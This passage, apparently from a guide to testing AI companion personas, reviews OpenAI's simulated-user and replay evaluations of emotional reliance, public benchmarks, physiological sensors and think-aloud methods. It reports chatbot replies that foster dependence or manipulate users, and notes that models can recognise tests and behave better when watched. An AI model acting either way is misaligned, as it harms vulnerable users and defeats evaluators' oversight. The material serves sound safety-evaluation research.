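OpenAI has since added simulated users. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released that July, describes these users as realistic but adversarial, meaning they try to draw out bad replies. Unlike the earlier test, which scored only the final reply in a conversation, this one scores every reply.

| Model | Emotional reliance score | Failing replies per 1,000 |
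|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.857 | 143 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.953 | 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.985 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.915 | 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.953 | 47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.976 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.957 | 43 |

The score is the share of the model's messages that complied with the policy, so it can make a model look safer than it would to someone reading whole conversations. If each conversation contains 20 replies and failures are independent, a score of 0.953 would mean that only 38% of conversations (0.953²⁰) were free of failures, compared with 74% at 0.985. Real failures probably cluster in a few bad conversations, so the true shares would be higher. A tester should report both the share of compliant messages and the share of conversations without failures, because one pleading message may be enough to keep a user awake.

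OpenAI built the test around situations that its existing models handled badly, so a score of 0.953 doesn't mean that 5% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use encourage dependence. OpenAI described its offline tests for GPT-5.1 similarly, as close to a worst case and typically made up of very long conversations in which an earlier model had already misbehaved. Scores are useful for comparing models on the same version of the test. For example, GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4.

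OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the versions released in August, includes the company's first separate tests for users under 18. The tests use difficult examples drawn from real conversations and apply stricter rules to teenagers. For example, the model must not engage in romantic role-play with them or offer itself as a substitute for real relationships. On emotional reliance, the Sol version scored 0.921 and the Luna version 0.927, and neither differed significantly from the model it replaced.

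OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories for under-18s, including emotional reliance, and in all three tests with simulated users. The smaller GPT-6 models showed no significant change on the simulated-user tests. In October, OpenAI introduced another test, MentalHealthBench, which its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes alongside the simulated-user tests.

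The results for voice are the most relevant to an evening companion. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports tests of a new voice model on prompts from real users and on synthetic prompts generated from the company's safety policies. On the synthetic prompts, the emotional reliance score rose from 0.72 for the old model to 0.91 for the new one. On the real users' prompts, it fell from 0.88 to 0.82, a change that was not statistically significant. OpenAI attributes the difference to real conversations often being more ambiguous, having longer histories and including users who keep trying to steer the model. Testing only on the synthetic prompts would have shown a large improvement that the real prompts did not confirm.

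### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's other approach starts from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took a representative sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from people who let the company use their data, and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader then counted the replies that broke the rules. Because the sample reflects normal use, the company can use the count to forecast how often the model will break the rules after release, and can later check that forecast.

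OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts for several GPT-5 models were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

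The GPT-5.4 forecast for emotional reliance was poor. Williams and colleagues predicted that 10.6 of every 100,000 replies would encourage harmful dependence, exclusivity or manipulation, slightly below the 12.6 they had measured for GPT-5.2. After release they measured 32.1, so the rate was three times the forecast and had risen instead of falling.

GPT-5.4 also has the best emotional reliance score in the table above. It scored better than GPT-5.2 with simulated users, but its measured failure rate with real users was about two and a half times as high. The two tests are not perfectly comparable, since the graders' instructions may differ and rates in real traffic shift from week to week. Still, anyone who chose between the two models by simulated-user score alone would have picked the one that did worse with real users.

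The failure rate in a test with adversarial simulated users can be much higher than the rate with real users. In the same figures, GPT-5.4 failed in 1,500 of every 100,000 replies to the simulated users and about 32 of every 100,000 replies to real ones.

Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers can reduce. Forecasts of emotional reliance may have a further problem, because the replay generates only one new reply and can't show a user growing closer to the new model over the following weeks. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, and the extra turns would still cover only one conversation.

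Replay has one clear advantage over simulated users, which is that a model is less likely to recognise it as a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The conventional tests covered coding, mathematics and misaligned behaviour, so the figure for tests involving emotional conversations could be lower. A tester can ask a model to classify the simulated users' transcripts in the same way, then rewrite the user profiles behind any it labels as tests.

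A new companion app has no past conversations to replay. When the researchers tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is accurate enough for a rough forecast of common failures, but it is doubtful that people who tried a free chatbot in 2023 represent people who talk to a companion every evening.

### Public benchmarks and other laboratories' tests

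A company without OpenAI's data can start with INTIMA, a public benchmark that Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face published in 2025. It has a fixed set of 368 prompts covering 31 companionship behaviours, such as a user naming the chatbot or confiding in it. A grader decides whether each reply reinforces companionship, maintains a boundary or does neither. In all four models the researchers tried, replies that reinforced companionship were more common than replies that maintained a boundary. INTIMA suits a quick comparison of the warm and neutral companions, but it can't detect drift because each prompt gets only one reply.

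Google DeepMind's *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) used simulated users in five-turn conversations to count 14 humanlike behaviours, including claims to have feelings and attempts to build a relationship. Most of these first appeared only after several turns, so a test with one reply per prompt would miss them. The team then had 1,101 people talk with a chatbot and found that the behaviours they had counted predicted how humanlike people thought it was. Most such benchmarks lack this check. It covers people's impressions of the chatbot, but not its effect on their mood or sleep.

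VERA-MH, from the mental health company Spring Health, focuses on suicide risk. One model plays users at different levels of risk, and another scores the chatbot using a guide that clinicians helped write. In a check by its developers, agreement on a scale corrected for chance was 0.77 among clinicians and 0.81 between the grading model and the clinicians' consensus. Both figures are good, probably in part because the guide's questions are about specific actions, such as whether the chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts. Equally clear questions about dependence would be harder to write.

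Axios reports on another set of clinician-led benchmarks, from the Seattle company Mpathic. The leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide, but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation. These harder cases are probably the more common ones for a companion app.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of its multi-turn test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. The company also had the models take over real conversations that older models had started, where a model has to change course if the earlier one went wrong. Opus 4.5 scored 70% on this test and Opus 4.1 scored 36%. Newer models have replaced both, but the lower scores are a reason to include conversations that have already gone badly when screening a persona. A persona update reaches existing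 users mid-relationship, and some of them will be used to hearing that the companion misses them.

### What a simulated user cannot feel

Game studios also use artificial players. Gudmundsson and colleagues (2018), working with King, the maker of *Candy Crush Saga*, trained a network on real players' moves to predict a person's next move. They then had it play new levels to estimate how hard people would find them. This works because the bot and the person face the same board and make the same kinds of moves.

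Predicting when players will give up takes more than estimating difficulty. For *Angry Birds Dream Blast*, Roohi and colleagues (2020) used bots to estimate the difficulty of each level, then fed the results into a simulated population whose members differed in skill, persistence and boredom. Boredom was just a number in the simulation, but the researchers could check whether it helped predict quitting because they had records of where real players had quit.

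A company with an unreleased persona has no such records. It could ask a simulated user to mark the affect grid after each conversation, but the answers, though always plausible, would come from the profile and from what the model has learned about how people describe their feelings. If the profile describes a lonely woman and the companion is kind to her, the simulated user will probably report comfort. Nothing happens to a simulated user between conversations, so it can't experience the harms that distinguish dependence from fondness, such as lying awake, going to work tired or putting off a call to a sister.

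Comparisons of simulated and real users give more reasons for caution. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and had some of them consult a chatbot. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, often because they left out important details or missed the right suggestion. Simulated patients did considerably better than the real participants, and the simulated patients' results did not predict where people would fail.

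*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on customer service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in much the same style as one another and showed too little frustration. They also rated the service more favourably than people did. If the same holds for companions, simulated users will understate how often a persona irritates people and overstate how much people like it. The study did not test companions, so the size of any such error is unknown.

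Tests with simulated users may overstate a problem as well as miss one. In August 2026 OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on self-harm with simulated users, scoring 0.901 against 0.967, but saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tested the model with live users. The first result may have been a false alarm, or the live test may have included too few such conversations to show a difference. With GPT-5.4, the tests with simulated users missed a real increase in undesirable replies, and OpenAI's offline tests also did not prevent the flattering update of April 2025.

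A bad result from screening with simulated users deserves more weight than a good one. If a warm companion persona tells a simulated user that it will be lonely without her, the company can find the line in the transcript and remove it before anyone hears it. A high score is weak grounds for release, because even after a thousand simulated conversations without such a line, the company knows only that those user profiles did not prompt it.

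The transcripts can also help plan the tests with people. The tester can find the moments where the warm and neutral versions differ most, such as the goodnight or the reply to bad news, and make sure participants reach them. After the tests, the tester can write simulated users to match the participants and check whether the simulation gives the same ranking of the two versions. If it doesn't, the company should rewrite the profiles before using them to screen the next persona.

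## Recording bodily responses during play and conversation

A person talking with the voice companion may have feelings that a simulated user can only describe, and some of these feelings show in the body. Game researchers began using body sensors because other methods have drawbacks. Interrupting a player to ask how he feels spoils the game, and asking afterwards produces one answer for the whole session. Video of the player's face and gestures is a rich source of data, but analysing it takes between 5 and 100 hours for every hour of footage, according to Mandryk and Atkins (2007) in *A fuzzy physiological approach for continuously modeling emotion during interaction with play*. Sensors record continuously and require no input from the player, but their recordings are hard to interpret.

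### What each sensor records

| Sensor | What it records | Usual inference |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | Sweat gland activity, from two electrodes on the fingers, palm or foot | Arousal |
| Facial electromyography (EMG) | Electrical activity in the muscles that smile and frown | Valence |
| Heart rate | Beats per minute | Arousal or effort |
| Heart rate variability | Variation in the time between beats | Stress, when it falls |
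| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Electrical activity of the brain, from electrodes on the scalp | Attention or drowsiness |
| Eye tracking | Where a person looks, and the width of the pupil | Attention, and arousal |

Skin conductance probably allows the safest of these inferences. The sweat glands in the palms and soles respond more to a person's mental state than to heat, and as sweat rises inside a gland, the skin conducts electricity better, even if it never feels damp. Only the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, controls these glands, so few other bodily processes interfere with the signal. However, skin conductance doesn't show whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, and it responds with a delay of one to four seconds, according to *A review of the use of psychophysiological methods in game research* (Kivikangas, Chanel and colleagues, 2011).

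Facial EMG adds a measure of valence, or whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant. Researchers attach small electrodes over the zygomaticus major, which pulls up the corners of the mouth, and the corrugator supercilii, which draws the brows together. Some also record from the muscle around the eye, which tends to tighten in a genuine smile. The electrodes detect contractions too small for an observer to see.

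Heart rate is harder to interpret because two systems control it. The sympathetic system speeds it up when a person is excited, and the parasympathetic system slows it down when a person is taking in information. A gripping moment can activate both at once. Heart rate variability is similarly ambiguous. Yannakakis, Martinez and Garbarino, in *Psychophysiology in Games*, cite evidence that its high-frequency component falls with anxiety and mental load, but this component also changes with breathing.

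EEG is precise to the millisecond, but games involve such complex visuals and responses that Kivikangas and colleagues found few attempts to use it. Eye tracking reliably shows what a person looked at, though a voice companion may have no screen. Pupils widen with arousal, but also when the screen darkens, which happens constantly in games.

### From raw signal to result

Raw skin conductance readings can't be compared between people, because one person's skin may conduct several times as well as another's for reasons unrelated to emotion. Researchers therefore process the signal before drawing conclusions from it.

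Researchers first record a baseline. Mandryk and Atkins had players rest for five minutes before each game, because earlier experiments had shown that filling in a questionnaire or talking to the experimenter changed the readings. Researchers then look for artefacts, which are changes in the signal that don't come from the body's response, such as those caused by a slipped electrode or by software counting a heartbeat twice. They correct or delete these and smooth the remaining signal. Mandryk and Atkins smoothed skin conductance by averaging it over five seconds.

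Then comes normalisation, which puts everyone on the same scale. Mandryk and Atkins used each player's own lowest and highest readings across the whole session:

normalised reading = 100 × (reading − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

A score of 100 therefore marks a person's highest arousal that day, so even someone who hardly reacts will score 100 at some point. As the researchers point out, frustration with a computer game is slight compared with the frustration of a flat tyre on the way to an important appointment.

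The last choice is between tonic and phasic analysis. Tonic analysis takes the average level over a whole session or condition, while phasic analysis measures the change just after a particular event. Ravaja, Saari and colleagues (2005), in *The Psychophysiology of Video Gaming*, criticised earlier game studies for relying on tonic measures, because a game can produce delight and annoyance within the same minute and an average combines the two responses. They compared the second before each event with the six seconds after it.

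In an invented example, a woman wears the electrodes on her foot while she talks with the warm and neutral versions of the voice companion. Her skin conductance ranges from 3.8 to 12.0 microsiemens over the evening. The video shows her kicking off a slipper at the 12.0 reading, so the tester deletes that stretch, and the highest remaining reading is 8.8. Her average is 6.0 with the warm version and 5.5 with the neutral one, or 44 and 34 on the normalised scale.

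This tonic result is weak evidence about the persona, because the warm version may just have got her to talk more. For the phasic result, the tester looks at the goodnight. In the second before the warm companion says it will miss her, the reading is 6.2. Three seconds later it peaks at 6.8, a rise of 0.6, or 12 points on her scale. With the neutral goodnight, the reading rises by 0.1, or 2 points.

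But people react a little whenever somebody addresses them, so the tester also checks a dull sentence from the warm companion, "I've set your alarm for seven", and finds a rise of 0.2, or 4 points. That leaves about 8 points that might come from what the companion said about missing her. Including the slipper reading would have widened her range from 5.0 to 8.2 and reduced her response to the goodnight from 12 points to about 7.

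A result from one goodnight and one person could easily be chance, so the tester would need many goodnights and many people. Even a reliable 8-point difference would mean only that the sentence aroused her more than a remark about an alarm clock did, not whether it touched or irritated her.

### What recordings of players have shown

In 2006, Richard Hazlett tested whether facial EMG can distinguish good moments in a game from bad ones. He recorded 13 boys playing a car racing game and used the video to pick out positive and negative events. According to *Gaming and HCI (Human-Computer Interaction)*, the smile muscle was more active at the positive events and the frown muscle at the negative ones. This is encouraging, but Hazlett already knew which events were good when he looked at the muscle activity, while someone testing a persona has the harder task of using muscle activity to infer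 whether an event was good.

Ravaja and colleagues had 36 Finnish students play a game in which the player bowls a monkey inside a transparent ball. The students' smile muscles became more active when the ball hit some pins. The same muscles also became more active when a poor throw sent the monkey off the edge of the lane into outer space, while the frown muscles relaxed and skin conductance rose. But when the game gave negative feedback on a poor throw and the students could only watch, the muscle around the eye relaxed, the heart slowed and skin conductance fell, although the fall in skin conductance narrowly missed statistical significance.

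The same group got a stranger result with a violent James Bond shooter, again with 36 young adults. When players wounded or killed an opponent, their skin conductance rose but their smile muscle activity fell, which the researchers took as a possible sign of anxiety. When Bond himself was wounded or killed, skin conductance rose, smile muscle activity increased and the frown muscle relaxed. Interpreted in the usual way, these facial responses suggest that players were upset when they killed an opponent and pleased when Bond died.

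Kivikangas and colleagues found the same response to the player's own death in another game, whether the opponent was a friend, a stranger or the computer. Killing did produce a positive response in that study, but only when the opponent was human. Nobody has shown why players smile when they die. It may be relief after a tense fight or amusement at a silly end, and the recordings can't distinguish between them. It is therefore risky for persona testers to assume that an event is unpleasant because it looks unpleasant, or that a smile means approval. For example, a user who smiles when her AI companion says it will miss her may find the line ridiculous.

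Nacke and Lindley (2009), in *Affective Ludology, Flow and Immersion in a First-Person Shooter*, compared whole levels of a game instead of single events. They built three levels for the shooter *Half-Life 2*. One was deliberately dull, with weak, repetitive enemies and plenty of ammunition. Another was atmospheric and rewarded exploration, and the last had combat that grew steadily harder. Twenty-five male students played each level for up to ten minutes. The combat level produced the highest skin conductance and the most smile muscle activity, and the researchers concluded that challenge brings excited pleasure. However, the players did not report this pleasure on the Game Experience Questionnaire, where the levels differed significantly only in challenge and tension, not in positive affect. The questionnaire has the weaknesses described earlier, so it may have missed a difference in pleasure.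 But players in a hard fight also clench their jaws, and an electrode on the cheek can pick that up. Everyone also played the levels in the same order, so part of the difference may come from how long people had been playing, and the published statistics imply that only 16 of the 25 players contributed to the sensor results.

Mandryk and Atkins more ambitiously tried to calculate named emotions from the signals. Their 12 participants, all young men, played a hockey game against a friend, a stranger and the computer, for five minutes each. The researchers wrote 22 rules to turn skin conductance, heart rate and the activity of the smile and frown muscles into arousal and valence. One rule gave high arousal for high skin conductance. Another 67 rules turned arousal and valence into boredom, challenge, excitement, frustration and fun. They used fuzzy logic, in which a reading can be partly "medium"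 and partly "high", so that the result changes smoothly instead of jumping at a boundary.

The researchers built the model using data from six players and tested it on the other six. Its estimates of fun and excitement correlated with what players reported. Its estimates of boredom and frustration did not, and its estimates of challenge fell as reported challenge rose. The model's rules were based on the assumption that arousal rises with challenge, but this was true of only about half the players. Some of the others said they tried to relax when the game got hard in order to play better.

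The model worked for the pleasant feelings but failed for the unpleasant ones, which matter more in a persona test. It may have failed because playing hockey with a friend caused little boredom or frustration for it to detect. The researchers also note that some emotions, such as pleasure in another's misfortune, have no obvious place on a map of arousal and valence. Guilt at leaving a companion, or longing for it, would be at least as hard to place.

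All these samples are small. Kivikangas and colleagues cite statisticians' advice that a study needs at least 28 people to detect even a large effect reliably. That minimum is somewhat strict for designs that compare players only with themselves, but six players are still too few to validate a model.

### One signal, many feelings

The players who smiled at their own deaths illustrate a general problem with inferring emotions from bodily responses. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* uses the term "fingerprints hypothesis" for the idea that each emotion has a bodily pattern specific enough to identify it. If this were true, a company could search its recordings for the pattern of guilt and count how often it appeared.

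In 2018 Siegel and colleagues tested whether each emotion has a distinct bodily pattern, using a meta-analysis of 202 laboratory studies that had induced emotions and recorded the body's response. Emotions changed the readings, but the patterns did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another, and responses to the same emotion varied considerably between studies. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* cites this result but still treats skin conductance as mainly a measure of arousal and facial muscle activity as a measure of valence. The evidence is a much stronger objection to identifying specific emotions from bodily responses than to using those responses to measure arousal and valence.

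*Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* relies on Kreibig's review of 134 studies, which found that anger changes the body in a consistent direction, for instance by raising heart rate and lowering heart rate variability. This is compatible with what Siegel and colleagues found, though it seems to point the other way. Anger may raise the heart rate nearly every time, but so may fear, excitement and climbing stairs, so a tester can't conclude from a faster pulse that a user is angry.

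Machine learning has not obviously solved this. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* describes how such studies usually work. Researchers choose film clips, music or scenarios that evoke typical cases of each emotion, preferably as different from each other as possible, then train a program to tell the recordings apart. A program that can separate terror from grief in such a study may be no use for recognizing the mild and mixed feelings of someone saying goodnight to an app.

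The same objection applies to software that reads facial expressions from a camera. The software estimates which facial muscles have moved, and many products then label the emotion. Estimating movement is reasonable enough, but the labels are a problem. A large 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded that people scowl in only a minority of cases when they are angry, and that they also scowl when they are not, for instance when concentrating. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw emotion labels from its face analysis service, and European law now restricts some uses of the technology.

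Cameras have practical problems too. Yannakakis and colleagues point out that cameras need good light, that some users see them as a threat to privacy, and that experienced players tend to sit still and silent. People who use an evening companion talk more than these players, but many will be in a dim room.

Even an accurate reading of sadness could mislead a tester. In a 2014 experiment by Lucas and colleagues, people talked with a virtual interviewer. Those who believed a computer was running it were less afraid of disclosing things about themselves, and displayed sadness more intensely, than those who believed a person was. A company that counted sad faces against a product would have rated the computer worse, even though people showed more sadness because they felt safe enough to do so.

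### Using sensors to choose the questions

Games researchers have a good way to handle these problems, which is to ask players what they felt instead of inferring it from the sensor. In the laboratory sessions described earlier, Mirza-babaei and colleagues used peaks in skin conductance only to choose which moments to ask the player about.

For comparison, two evaluators also studied video of the same six players without the sensor data. Together, the two approaches found 89 problems in two shooting games. Both found 29 of them, only the evaluators found another 34, and only the sensors and interview found the other 26. The evaluators caught about 90% of the problems with controls, menus and instructions, but missed seven of the eleven problems with emotion and immersion.

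The comparison does not quite show that the sensors were responsible for those seven, because players in the sensor condition explained their own experience afterwards, while the evaluators had only the video and whatever players had happened to say aloud. The interview may account for most of the difference. A company could easily check this by mixing some randomly chosen moments in with the peaks it replays, without telling the participant or the interviewer which are which. If the random moments prompt just as many complaints, the sensors are not worth using.

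Mirza-Babaei later developed biometric storyboards, which show designers a game's events alongside the player's comments and bodily changes on one chart. *How Does It Play Better?* (Mirza-Babaei, Nacke and colleagues, 2013) tested whether these storyboards lead to better games by comparing versions that designers had revised with storyboards, with an ordinary user test, and with no user test. The storyboard versions were significantly better in visuals, fun and gameplay quality than the versions designed without testing. The ordinary test did not bring a significant advantage.

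This is the best evidence that sensor data can lead to a better game, but it doesn't show that storyboards beat ordinary testing. Storyboards beat no testing and ordinary testing did not clearly do so, but ranking storyboards above ordinary testing would require a significant difference between those two. Storyboards also include the player's comments and a clear layout, either of which could have helped the designers. Mirza-Babaei's thesis, *Biometric storyboards* (2014), presents the method as an extension of existing ones, not a replacement.

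*Improving level design through game user research* describes a later comparison that was less favourable to sensors. Researchers changed three levels of a *Super Mario* clone based on interviews, records of play and body sensors, combined in pairs, and then measured how well the changes had worked. Interviews showed most clearly what to improve. However, players of a simple platform game can usually say what annoyed them. A persona's effects may be harder to put into words, in which case sensors would have more to contribute, but this can't be assumed.

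### Recording a conversation with a chatbot

Hazlett and Benedek (2007), in *Measuring emotional valence to understand the user's experience of software*, used facial EMG to study ordinary software rather than games. They recorded 16 people looking at mock-ups of new operating system features and 15 people using one of two versions of a media player, then combined the recordings with what people said and how well they performed. Participants could look and click in silence for most of the session, unlike users of a voice companion, who have to speak.

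Speaking interferes with facial EMG because the muscles that make a smile also help to shape words. An electrode on the skin picks up activity from neighbouring muscles around the mouth and jaw as well, and it can't distinguish a smile from a long "ee". Filtering does not help much, since speech and smiling produce electrical activity at overlapping frequencies. Nacke (2013) states in *An Introduction to Physiological Player Metrics for Evaluating Games* that participants cannot talk, laugh or chew gum during a recording. Software that reads facial expressions from a camera has similar difficulty when the mouth is moving.

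The tester can partly avoid this problem by analysing only the stretches in which the companion speaks and the user listens, such as the one containing the goodnight. But people murmur, laugh and get ready to answer while they listen, so the tester has to check the audio and discard those moments. A warm companion will probably cause more of them. The frown muscle is less affected because it is further from the mouth, although people also move their brows for emphasis.

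Speech also affects the other sensors. It changes breathing, which changes heart rate variability, so a persona that gets people to talk more could alter the reading without affecting their stress. Typing avoids this problem but moves the fingers, where skin conductance electrodes usually go. Mirza-babaei and colleagues suggest placing the electrodes on the foot for players who need their hands, which would also suit people who type.

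Timing is also harder in conversation. Ravaja and colleagues studied events with exact starting points, which they found by going through the video frame by frame, and no other scored event regularly followed within six seconds. A spoken sentence lasts several seconds, and the user may anticipate how it will end. Without an eye tracker, the tester knows when text appeared but not when the user read it.

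Researchers still record bodily responses much less often during chatbot conversations than during play. In a 2019 experiment, Ciechanowski and colleagues measured muscle activity, breathing, heart activity and skin conductance while people used either a plain text chatbot or one with an animated avatar. People had weaker bodily reactions to the text chatbot, and they also reported less negative feeling and found it less uncanny, so the physical measurements were consistent with the questionnaire answers. But the avatar added a face and movement, so we can learn little from the study about how responses would differ between two companions that vary only in warmth.

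In the best-known recent study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues recorded EEG from 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. Activity in different parts of the brain was least closely connected in the ChatGPT group, but people who let a chatbot draft an essay are doing a different task from people who write one. The study was also about mental effort, so it doesn't show whether a persona comforts or upsets anyone. Neither study followed users through weeks of personal conversation with a companion, which is when the effects found by Kirk and colleagues appeared.

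Sensors have a fair chance of detecting distress, but not the other harms a persona test must find. A user who is frightened or angry will often show a peak in skin conductance, and the tester can replay that moment and ask the user about it. Sadness and loneliness are harder to detect because they can be low in arousal, and the bowlers' skin conductance tended to fall when they received negative feedback. A tester who looks only for peaks could miss sadness at the end of a conversation, which grew over the month in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. It would be sensible to replay every goodbye, even those without a peak.

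Dependence has no known bodily signature. It involves a need that persists over time and what the person gives up for it, and researchers can observe neither in an hour in a laboratory. The closest candidate comes from addiction research, where people with a drug habit show small rises in heart rate and sweating when they see the drug. But when Carter and Tiffany pooled such studies in 1999, reported cravings changed much more than these bodily responses, so asking about cravings would have been cheaper and more sensitive. In games research, Kivikangas and colleagues mention then-unpublished work in which skin conductance and facial EMG during an experiment predicted how much people played over the next three weeks. If that held for AI companions, these measures might help forecast use, but heavy use may reflect enthusiasm rather than dependence.

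Bodily sensors can't detect manipulation, because whether a sentence is manipulative depends partly on the sentence itself. A user's body responds to what she believes. If she believes that an AI companion will miss her, her skin conductance may rise just as it would if a friend said the same thing and meant it. A flat reading doesn't rule out manipulation either, since a line can keep her talking for another half hour without exciting her.

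## Asking people to think aloud, and interviewing them afterwards

A peak on a sensor trace shows a tester which moment to examine, but the tester has to ask the user what she was feeling. Users can think aloud during use or answer questions later, with or without a recording to help them remember. Psychologists have long disagreed about how much to trust either kind of report, and its reliability depends largely on exactly what the researcher asks.

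### How a think-aloud session runs

In the standard procedure, the researcher asks the participant to say whatever comes to mind, without explaining or justifying it. The participant first practises on an unrelated task, such as counting, from memory, the windows in a house they used to live in. If they go quiet during the session, the researcher says only "keep talking". *Temporal Assessment of Self-Regulated Learning by Mining Students’ Think-Aloud Protocols* treats both the practice and the prompting as essential. It adds that a long silence may mean the task is hard, or that the person is doing it automatically.

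Practitioners are often less strict. According to Hertzum's *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests* (2024), many evaluators ask for reasons and opinions, with questions such as "Do you think this was easy or difficult to find?"

Afterwards the researchers transcribe the recording, divide it into remarks and sort these into categories, which is called coding. Van den Broek (2026), in *Using think-aloud methods to investigate inter- and intra-individual differences in reading processes*, describes studies in which people commented after every sentence of a text. Several raters sorted the comments into types, such as paraphrases, predictions and emotional reactions, and settled disagreements by discussion. Gow, Cairns and colleagues (2010), studying a shooting game in *Capturing Player Experience with Post-Game Commentaries*, gave each remark two labels, one for the experience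 and one for its object. They labelled the remark "I was really happy about this, as I love sniper games" as "happy" and "sniper". Two labels would also suit a companion app, because the company needs to know both that a user felt guilty and which sentence she felt guilty about.

However, neutral prompts may not bring out many feelings. In the reading studies that van den Broek summarises, schoolchildren rarely mentioned an emotional reaction, whether they read well or badly. A tester who wants to hear about guilt will probably have to ask about feelings, which carries a risk.

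### Which thoughts people can report

The usual account of this risk comes from Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argue that people can report what they are attending to, a handful of items in short-term memory. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head can report reaching 315 on the way to 765, but not how she retrieved the product of 7 and 5, because it simply came to her.

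Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbal report. At level 1, the thought is already in words and the person only has to say it. At level 2, she first has to put the thought into words, for instance by describing a mental picture, which may slow her down but adds nothing new to her thinking. At level 3, the researcher asks about something she would not otherwise attend to, such as her reasons, and finding an answer changes the course of her thoughts.

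Fox, Ericsson and Best later tested this account in a meta-analysis of 94 studies. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* reports that people who only voiced their thoughts performed about as well as people who worked in silence, while people who also had to explain themselves performed better. This improvement is a concern for testers because it means that having to explain a task changes how people do it.

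These results are about performance, but a persona test measures feelings, which may weaken when people put them into words. In a 2007 brain-imaging experiment by Lieberman and colleagues, people showed less activity in the amygdala, a region that responds to threat, when they chose a word for the emotion in a photographed face than when they responded to similar pictures without naming the emotion. If this also happens with a companion, a user who says "that makes me feel bad about leaving" may feel less bad for having said it, and the session would understate her distress.

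The wording of questions matters just as much in an interview. Ericsson and Simon note that anyone can say yes to "Did you do X?" without remembering anything, whereas a person who brings up X unprompted has probably done it. General questions are also weak, because people may answer them with theories about themselves. Ericsson and Simon contrast them with a 1950s technique in which interviewers asked pilots returning from combat to recall one occasion when they had felt badly disoriented and describe what had caused it. An interviewer could likewise ask a companion user about the last time she meant to stop talking and didn't. The company would learn more from her answer than from asking "Does it keep you up at night?", although that question is easier to answer.

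### Talking during play or over a replay

Talking may disrupt play, and the trade publication Game Developer notes that some players have real difficulty with it. The alternative is to record the session and have the player comment on the replay. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Testing Methods*, the player then doesn't have to talk while playing, but the session takes longer.

Hertzum pooled 29 studies comparing the two approaches, mostly on websites but also on several games. People who talked during use took longer over their tasks, by a little under half a standard deviation, but completed about as many of them. Prokop and colleagues tested a game with 31 people and found success rates of 67% for those who talked while playing and 72% for those who talked afterwards, which is not a significant difference. The evidence that talking disrupts play is therefore weaker than one might expect,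 given how often people say it does. But critics think talking destroys players' absorption in a game, and players can finish a level without being absorbed in it.

Thinking aloud and commenting afterwards also uncovered similar numbers of problems, as long as people had something to jog their memories. In one study in Hertzum's review, 90 people tested a very simple mobile game. They reported an average of 6.3 problems each when they talked while playing, 6.0 when they watched a replay, and 4.3 when they only answered questions afterwards. Hertzum concludes that people who comment afterwards probably give more explanations and suggestions, but the three or four small studies behind this conclusion disagree, and the pooled differences are not statistically significant.

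In *A comparison of think-aloud and post-task interview for usability testing with children* (2004), 25 children aged 9 to 11 reported more problems when they thought aloud than when an adult interviewed them after the task. The difference disappeared once the researchers added the problems they had observed themselves. Observation can fill such gaps in software testing because an observer can see a child press the wrong button. It will not make up for what an interview about a persona misses, because a tester can't see a user feel guilty.

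Thinking aloud helps researchers find problems when the participants are adults. In *An Empirical Study of the Effects of Three Think-Aloud Protocols*, researchers assigned 43 people to work in silence or to think aloud in one of three ways, and they identified about twice as many problems when people talked.

Replay depends on memory, which has its own biases. Soleimani (2019) warns of the peak-end effect, in which people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its last one. With a companion, the last moment is the goodnight, so an affectionate goodnight could improve a user's memory of a dull conversation, and a clinging one could spoil her memory of a good one. Replaying the conversation from the start should reduce this bias, since she comments on each part as it comes up. Replay comments can be quite accurate about simple facts. When Guan and colleagues compared people's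 comments with recordings of their eye movements, 88% of the things people mentioned matched what they had looked at, 9% were misplaced and 3% were invented. Comments about feelings can't be checked this way, because there is no equivalent recording of what people felt.

### Twenty-eight players and three mobile games

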